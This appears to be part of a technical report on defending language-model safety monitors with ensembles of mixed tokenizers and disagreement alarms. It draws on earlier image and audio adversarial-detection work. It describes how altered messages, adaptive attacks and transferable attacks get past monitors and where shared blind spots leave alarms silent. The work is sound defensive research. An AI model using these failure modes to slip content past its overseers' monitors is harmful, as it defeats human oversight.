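The first step is to turn these base models into monitors by giving each the same further training, on the same labeled messages in the same order, to score how harmful a message is. Four tokenizers would be enough to start with: Llama-3.2 (BPE without normalization), XGLM (Unigram with NFKC), mBERT (WordPiece with unknown tokens) and ByT5 (bytes).

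The comparison needs a control, because training runs that start from different random values produce slightly different models, and even two monitors with the same tokenizer will sometimes disagree. It should test whether two tokenizers give more protection than two runs with one tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three versions of the Llama-3.2 model from different starting values, with the training data in the same order, and these can form a control ensemble. A control for each of the other tokenizers would need at least one more training run.

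The mixed pairs should also use different starting values. The original fourteen models shared some starting embeddings, so two of them could be more alike than two models started separately. Pairing a retrained Llama-3.2 model with the original XGLM model avoids this problem.

For tokenizers A and B, the experiment would measure how often both monitors in a pair miss the same altered harmful message. It would test three pairs: two monitors with A, two with B, and one of each. Comparing the mixed pair with the average of the other two would be misleading. If monitors with A miss 20% of altered messages, monitors with B miss 40%, and all errors are independent, both monitors would miss 4% of messages in the A pair, 16% in the B pair, and 8% in the mixed pair. The mixed pair would beat the 10% average of the other two even though its errors are no more independent than theirs.

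| Pair | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| A and A | 4% |
| A and B | 8% |
| B and B | 16% |

The mixed pair beats the matched pairs' average of 10%, but a defender would do better with two monitors that both use A. Mixing tokenizers is worthwhile only if the mixed pair beats the better matched pair.

All pairs should use the same combination rule and have the same false alarm rate, say 1%, on clean harmless messages. Testers can build the test set as they would for a single monitor, in the five languages the models support. They should report the chance term and the correlation term separately, to show whether a mixed pair did better because its members were more accurate or because they made different mistakes.

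Joint misses are rare, so the test has to be large. If both monitors in a pair miss the same 9% of 300 altered messages, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is too wide to detect a modest benefit. With 1,000 messages, it is just under 2 points. Testing every pair on the same messages will make the comparison more precise.

The whole test should then run again with the same normalization step in front of every monitor, to separate the effects of cleaning from those of segmentation. If mixed pairs beat the better of the matched pairs only without the shared step, their advantage came from cleaning, and a defender could get it more easily by giving one monitor a normalized copy of the input. If they still win with the shared step, segmentation itself provides some protection. If they never win, a defender can ignore the tokenizer and choose monitors on accuracy.

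The last stage should involve an adaptive attack, in which testers with full knowledge of the monitors try to defeat them, spending the same effort on mixed and matched pairs. Two monitors that rarely fail on the same random alteration may still share a weakness that a determined attacker can find.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to small models, since larger ones may depend less on the tokenizer. Repeating the most informative pair at 7 billion parameters, the largest size Altıntaş and colleagues trained, would show whether the effect shrinks in larger models.

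### Choosing a partner now

Until someone runs that experiment, a defender can measure joint misses directly on the monitors that are for sale. Gorbett and colleagues recommend this rather than relying on family or accuracy alone. A joint miss can occur only on a message that the existing monitor missed, so the defender needs to test each candidate on only those messages, plus a full set of harmless ones to measure its false alarm rate.

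Suppose the existing monitor misses 60 of 600 altered harmful messages. One candidate catches 35 of the 60 and another catches 28, which gives joint miss rates of 4.2% and 5.3%. With only 60 messages, this difference could easily be due to chance. The defender should collect more misses before choosing, and then test the chosen candidate on new messages, because the best of many candidates usually does better on the messages used to select it than on new ones.

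A defender can choose a third monitor the same way, by looking for one that catches messages the first two both miss. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the first five supplied 90% of the effective votes, so a defender should expect each added monitor to help less than the one before.

Part of the shared error can be measured without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that accept both claims must have made a mistake together. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on their shared error. The actual shared error may be much higher, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one give consistent answers and aren't counted. A defender could try this with monitors that answer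 questions about a message, for instance by separately asking each monitor whether the message requests a certain kind of help and whether it doesn't.

Tokenizer settings are still useful for choosing which candidates to test. It makes sense to test a monitor that keeps invisible characters if the existing one deletes them, or one that applies NFKC if the existing one applies no normalization. When two candidates have similar joint miss rates and false alarm rates, the one that cleans text differently from the existing monitor is probably safer, since it may also catch some alterations that the test didn't include.

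## Using disagreement between monitors as an alarm

If an altered message misleads one monitor but not another, their scores will be further apart than usual. A defender can treat that gap as a warning without knowing which monitor is right.

Disagreement between monitors works as an alarm only if two conditions hold. First, monitors trained for the same task should give similar scores to most harmless messages, because these are easy to judge. Second, an alteration that exploits one tokenizer should change that monitor's score while leaving the other monitors' scores roughly the same.

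### A disagreement score

The simplest disagreement score for a group of monitors is:

D = highest score − lowest score

The defender calculates D for a large sample of harmless messages and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. With 10,000 harmless messages and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that only 100 of them exceed. This method needs no examples of attacks, so the defender doesn't have to guess which alterations an attacker will try.

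The scores need a common scale. Calibrating the monitors on a shared test set provides one, so that, for example, about 30% of the test messages a monitor scores near 0.3 are harmful. Ranking each score against harmless test messages works for averaging but not for detecting disagreement, because it spreads harmless messages evenly from 0 to 1, and raw scores of 0.02 and 0.04 could end up far apart.

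In the invented example below, monitor A applies no normalization, B applies NFKC, and C reads bytes. Each flags messages that score above 0.80, and the threshold for D is 0.35.

| Message | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless recipe | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | passes |
| Harmful request in plain text | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.04 | all three monitors flag it |
| The same request, altered | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.78 | B flags it and D raises an alarm |
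| A vaguer harmful request, altered | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.56 | only D raises an alarm |
| Harmless question about an overdose | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.44 | only D raises an alarm |
| Harmful request that misleads all three | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 | passes |

How much the alarm adds depends on how the defender combines the verdicts. Under the any-flag rule, B's flag already catches the altered request in the third row. Under averaging, the request scores 0.58 and passes, so only the alarm catches it.

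With the any-flag rule, the alarm flags additional messages only when no monitor reaches 0.80 but D exceeds 0.35. The defender could catch the same messages by lowering every monitor's threshold to 0.35, but that would also flag messages that get middling scores from all three monitors. A fair test of whether the alarm is better than lower thresholds would set both to the same false alarm rate and count the altered harmful messages each one misses.

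### Feature squeezing

Checking for disagreement became popular in research on images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it, for example with fewer colors or with neighboring pixels smoothed together. Simplifying an ordinary photograph shouldn't change what the classifier recognizes in it. If somebody has made tiny changes to mislead the classifier, simplifying the image may erase them and change the prediction.

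The classifier gives a probability to each possible label. The disagreement score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If there are several simplified copies, the system uses the largest score. For a monitor with only two possible verdicts, the disagreement score is twice the gap between the two harmfulness scores.

Xu and colleagues chose each threshold using clean images, at most 5% of which could exceed it. The table shows results on new images.

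| Images | Threshold | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small color photographs | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Larger photographs | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The digits are already nearly black and white, so simplifying them hardly affected the classifier's predictions and the threshold could be very low. The photographs lost real information, so their threshold had to be higher. Text normalization should resemble the digit case in languages where it leaves ordinary prose unchanged. The threshold still needs to be checked on new data, because the false alarm rate in the last row was well above the 5% target.

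In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) applied the idea to a model that recognizes spoken commands. They compared its output on a recording with its output on six processed copies, such as compressed versions. Flagging a recording when the model recognized a different word in at least three copies caught 88.1% of attacks, and 96.1% of the flags were right. Flagging recordings by the largest difference in the model's outputs caught 92.4%, but only 76.9% of those flags were right. Half the test recordings were attacks, so these figures imply false alarm rates of about 4% and 28%.

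The team set different thresholds for the two rules, which explains part of that gap. But a maximum is sensitive to the least reliable comparison. D has the same weakness, because a single erratic monitor can trigger it.

### Comparing two models

In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018), Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues objected that feature squeezing uses the same model twice, so an attacker has only one model to study. They compared two image classifiers with different designs by giving both models' outputs to a third classifier, which learned to separate clean images from attacks. This third classifier took the place of a threshold on the difference between the outputs.

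It detected at least 91% of the attacks in each main test. But on the small photographs, judging by the published accuracies, it also flagged roughly 7% to 11% of clean images. Each attack targeted only one of the two models, chosen at random, so the results don't show what would happen if an attack targeted both.

### MVP-EARS

The best-known result of this kind comes from speech recognition. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) describes a system called MVP-EARS. It adapts N-version programming, which Knight and Leveson had tested, by replacing independently written programs with independently built speech recognizers.

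The attacks were recordings that a person hears as one sentence but a recognizer transcribes as another. In one, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't". The targeted recognizer, Mozilla's DeepSpeech 0.1.0, transcribed it as "A sight for sore eyes", while Google's and Amazon's services transcribed it correctly.

MVP-EARS works in three steps:

1. The target recognizer and one or more auxiliary recognizers each transcribe the recording.
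2. The software converts the transcripts to a code for how the words sound, so that harmless confusions between similar-sounding words count for little. It then scores the similarity of each auxiliary transcript to the target's, from 0 to 1.
3. A small classifier decides from these similarity scores whether the recording is an attack.

Zeng and colleagues tested it on 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 attacks. They made or obtained 1,800 of the attacks with full knowledge of the target recognizer, and made the other 600 without that knowledge.

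| Auxiliary recognizers | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

Even a slightly newer version of the target was different enough to expose nearly every attack. A recognizer's accuracy mattered more than its difference from the target. With Kaldi, which often mistranscribed ordinary speech, detection accuracy fell below 80%. Wei and Liu (2020) also argue in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* that models less accurate than the one they protect make a poor ensemble for this purpose. A weak monitor with an unusual tokenizer would probably disagree with the others too often to be useful.

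The system doesn't need examples of attacks. Zeng and colleagues set a threshold using only ordinary recordings, with a false alarm rate under 5%, and each auxiliary on its own still detected at least 99.83% of the attacks.

This depended on the assumption that an attack on one recognizer would not transfer to others. Every attack in the collection targeted DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the researchers had tried and failed to make attacks that transferred. They expected such attacks eventually, so they simulated them by giving the classifier invented similarity scores. A classifier trained only on the real attacks detected 99.83% of simulated attacks that fooled the target and one auxiliary, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled the target and two auxiliaries. Training on simulated attacks reduced the miss rate to about 2% but raised the false alarm rate to 3.47%. Detection still required at least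 one recognizer to transcribe the recording correctly.

### When audio attacks began to transfer

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reported that transferable audio attacks were feasible, contrary to an earlier conclusion that they were not. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then tested one set of attack recordings on twelve recognizers they hadn't used to make it. Six of them transcribed 50% to 81% of the attacker's intended words.

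Whether the attacks transferred depended on the recognizers' training. The six had all started with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts. Two recognizers pretrained on other collections of speech produced about 20% of the attacker's words, while the four without such pretraining produced 6% to 8%. Olivier and colleagues suggest that such pretraining teaches different models overlapping features. Monitors adapted from similarly pretrained language models may likewise share weaknesses, even when their tokenizers differ.

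The attacks in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) went much further, with an average success rate of 100% on four online services and on 16 open-source recognizers, without sending the targets any trial recordings. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) reports further gains on three modern recognizers. The 99.88% figure therefore measures how well MVP-EARS detected the attacks of its time, and it can't be assumed to hold against later ones.

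Disagreement is also a weaker alarm for text monitors than for recognizers. Two misled recognizers can produce different nonsense, which still counts as disagreement. They agree only if both produce the attacker's sentence or something close to it. But two text monitors agree whenever both miss a harmful message. Their scores may still differ, but both will be low.

### Attacks aimed at every member

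The main objection to a disagreement alarm is that an attacker who knows about it can look for inputs that mislead all the monitors in the same way. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined image defenses against such adaptive attacks, and all three failed. The remaining question is how much more an attacker had to change an image to fool the combined defenses.

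| Combined defense | Effect on the change needed |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing on digits | 23% more than for its strongest component |
| Feature squeezing on small photographs | less than for its strongest component |
| Group of general and specialist classifiers | 81% more than for one classifier |
| Three separate attack detectors | 60% more than with no detector |

The changed photographs still looked normal. Attacks made for one of the three detectors also fooled the others in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. This helps explain why adding detectors gave so little protection.

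Xu and colleagues replied by running the adaptive attack on their own digit detector, which had a much lower threshold than the one He and colleagues had attacked. The attack succeeded 68% of the time, or 24% to 44% of the time when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. The success rate fell to 1% or less under a common limit on how much any pixel may change. The attack took about 60 times as long as an ordinary one.

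Randomizing the simplification cut the 68% to 17%, but an attack designed for the randomness raised it back to 46.5%, often with visible damage to the images. Soon after, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger attacks could easily bypass the combined detector with little visible distortion.

Training the members to disagree doesn't solve the problem either. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, rewarded five image classifiers for giving different answers on randomly disturbed images. Their ensemble detected 48.8% of one kind of attack on small photographs, but 27.1% when the attack also aimed to make the members agree.

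In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks. Three of the defenses were ensembles. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5% for one ensemble, from 48% to zero for another, and to 1.5% for the third.

These three ensembles combined their members' predictions and did not raise an alarm when members disagreed. Tramèr and colleagues leave readers to work out whether the first would become more robust if it rejected every image on which its members disagreed. But all three depended on the same assumption as a disagreement alarm, that an input which misleads one member will not mislead the rest. A defender should therefore treat a developer's own test as weak evidence and have people who want to break the alarm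 test it.

### Higher costs and fewer usable inputs

An alarm that an adaptive attacker can defeat may still make attacks harder. Suppose 30% of an attacker's altered messages mislead any given monitor. If three monitors' errors are independent, only 2.7% mislead all three, so the attacker needs 37 attempts on average instead of about 3. Correlated errors reduce the number of attempts needed, and if the same messages mislead every monitor, the attacker again needs only about 3.

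The extra attempts matter most when the attacker has to make them on the live service, where failures can leave evidence. Xu and colleagues' detectors flagged 20% to 25% of attacks that had failed to mislead the classifier. If each failed attempt on a text service had an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, ten failed attempts would raise at least one alarm 89% of the time. But an attacker's attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower.

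Someone with copies of the monitors can search in private and leave no such evidence. Keeping one monitor secret should help, but it may not be enough, since Fang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on services they had never queried.

The alarm can also restrict which attacks succeed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably miss an attack whose hidden command resembles what the speaker really says. They count this as progress, because earlier attackers could hide a command in any recording. A text attack faces similar limits, because every monitor must score it low and the monitored model must still understand it. Text may give attackers less room for subtle changes than images, where they can alter every pixel slightly. Normalization also removes some alterations that a reader wouldn't notice.

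That argument is plausible, but the text studies from 2025 and 2026 described here support it only indirectly. None measured how much a disagreement alarm hinders an attacker who knows about it. *STEGOGUARD-LM* comes closest in design because one component uses differences between two language models' scores, but it is designed to detect hidden messages in a model's output.

The evidence is also mixed on whether monitors with different tokenizers make different mistakes on altered text. Tao and colleagues' results suggest they do, but Altıntaş and colleagues' results on styled text suggest they often don't. The alarm will probably catch many careless alterations, but the image and audio results give little reason to rely on it against an adaptive attack.

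### Two tests for text

A defender can compare different monitors on the same input, as bi-model mismatch does, or compare one monitor's scores on raw and normalized copies of a message, which is closer to feature squeezing.

| | Different monitors, one input | One monitor, raw and normalized copies |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | tokenizer, training, size and judgment | only the characters that normalization changes |
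| What it can detect | any alteration that affects the monitors unequally | alterations that normalization reverses |
| Gap on ordinary English | small, but rarely zero | zero if normalization changes nothing |
| Main cause of false alarms | hard or ambiguous messages | normalization that damages the text |
| Extra cost | another monitor on every message | a second run only when the copies differ |

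Only the comparison of raw and normalized copies isolates a character-level cause. The same model scores both copies, so if it always gives the same score to the same text, the changed characters must account for the gap. Using one model twice makes the result easy to interpret, although Monteiro and colleagues saw it as a weakness.

A character-level cause isn't proof of tampering, though, so the defender should check the log of replacements.

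Earlier results give a rough idea of how often this test would detect an alteration. Mady and colleagues trained a detector on raw text, and its detection rates imply that normalization changed its verdict on at least 11% of machine-written texts with look-alike letters and 23% of those with zero-width spaces. For the Polish classifier *Baszta*, the figure for look-alike letters was only 5.5%.

The test finds alterations that affect the monitor's score, so these low rates aren't a failure. If the monitor gives both copies the same verdict, the alteration didn't cause an error, although both verdicts could still be wrong. The log of replacements records the alterations that don't affect the score.

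Misspellings are a bigger gap, because normalization doesn't change them. Comparing different monitors can reveal them, so it makes sense to run both tests when the monitors disagree about a message. In the invented example below, two monitors score two messages before and after normalization.

| Message | Copy | Monitor A | Monitor B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | raw | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
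| First | normalized | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Second | raw | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Second | normalized | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Normalizing the first message closes the gap by raising A's score, so unusual characters had lowered that score. Normalizing the second message changes neither score. The monitors may judge the message differently, or it may contain an alteration that normalization doesn't cover.

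### Silent failures and false alarms

The alarm stays silent when every monitor makes the same mistake. This can happen because the monitors share training data, or because none of them normalizes styled letters or can decode a cipher. Low disagreement is therefore not evidence that a message is safe, and the defender shouldn't skip other checks because of it.

Monitors also disagree about messages that nobody has altered. Some messages are hard to label even for people; the two annotators of *SinoGlyphBench* often gave the same Chinese message different labels. Other disagreements come from differences in policy. If one monitor's training labels treated medical questions about overdoses as harmful and another's did not, the two will regularly disagree about such questions. A defender can reduce the alarms caused by policy differences by comparing only categories of harm that all the monitors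 define the same way.

False alarms may be most common for people who write in dialects or minority languages. A monitor trained on little text in a language gives less reliable scores for it, and its tokenizer may split ordinary words into many pieces. The gap between monitors' scores then reflects how well each one handles text in that language.

A threshold tuned on familiar input can raise many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar input. Bagnall and colleagues tuned the threshold for their image ensemble on clean images, and it flagged 0.9% of clean digits and 4.6% of clean photographs. When they added harmless random noise, it flagged 30.4% of the digits and 39.2% of the photographs. The false alarm rate for MVP-EARS may also be too low, because its ordinary recordings came from a collection of English audiobooks, and a further test with noisy speech used only speakers with US accents.

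An overall false alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose the threshold flags 1% of all harmless messages but 20% of those in a dialect, which make up 2% of the total. The dialect then accounts for 40% of the false alarms, and a harmless message in it is about 33 times as likely to be flagged as any other harmless message.

The defender should therefore measure the rate separately for each language and dialect. The best remedy is probably to leave a monitor out of the comparison in languages it handles badly, for the same reason that Zeng and colleagues did better without Kaldi. A higher threshold for one dialect would also reduce false alarms, but it would give attackers a reason to write in that dialect.

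### What to do when the alarm goes off

Most alarms will be false if manipulated messages are rare, so an alarm should lead to a closer check, not a penalty. Wei and Liu recommend repairing inputs first and then looking for attacks the repair did not fix. For text, the first step is to normalize the message and run all the monitors again.

| Scores after normalization | Likely explanation | Next step |
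|---|---|---|
| All high | unusual characters hid a harmful message | treat the message as flagged |
| All low | unusual characters confused a monitor | pass it, unless normalization removed hidden text |
| Still far apart | hard content, misspelling or an unfamiliar language | send it to a stronger reader |

If the log shows that normalization removed many invisible characters, the defender should decode them or send the raw text to the stronger reader.

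The stronger reader is usually a larger model that would cost too much to run on every message. It should receive both copies, as data, not instructions, along with the list of replaced characters. It must also be able to read the message's language and, ideally, should clean text differently from the monitors that disagreed. Otherwise it may repeat one monitor's mistake with more confidence.

A majority vote among the original monitors is a poor substitute, because it could overrule the only monitor that received an important word intact.

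If the stronger reader is uncertain, or if a mistake in either direction would do serious harm, a person should make the decision. The reviewer has to read the language or dialect well, and the software should highlight the replaced characters.

The defender also has to decide what to do while the check is running. If the monitored model is about to send money or delete files, it makes sense to hold the action until the check finishes. For an ordinary question, a long delay may do more harm than the small risk that the alarm is right, so the defender could let the model answer and review the exchange afterwards.

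Reviewed alarms provide labeled examples for later tests, and repeated alarms from one account may indicate that someone is searching for a message that gets past the monitors. The defender should also send the stronger reader a random sample of messages that raised no alarm, because this is the only way to find messages that every monitor misclassified in the same way.
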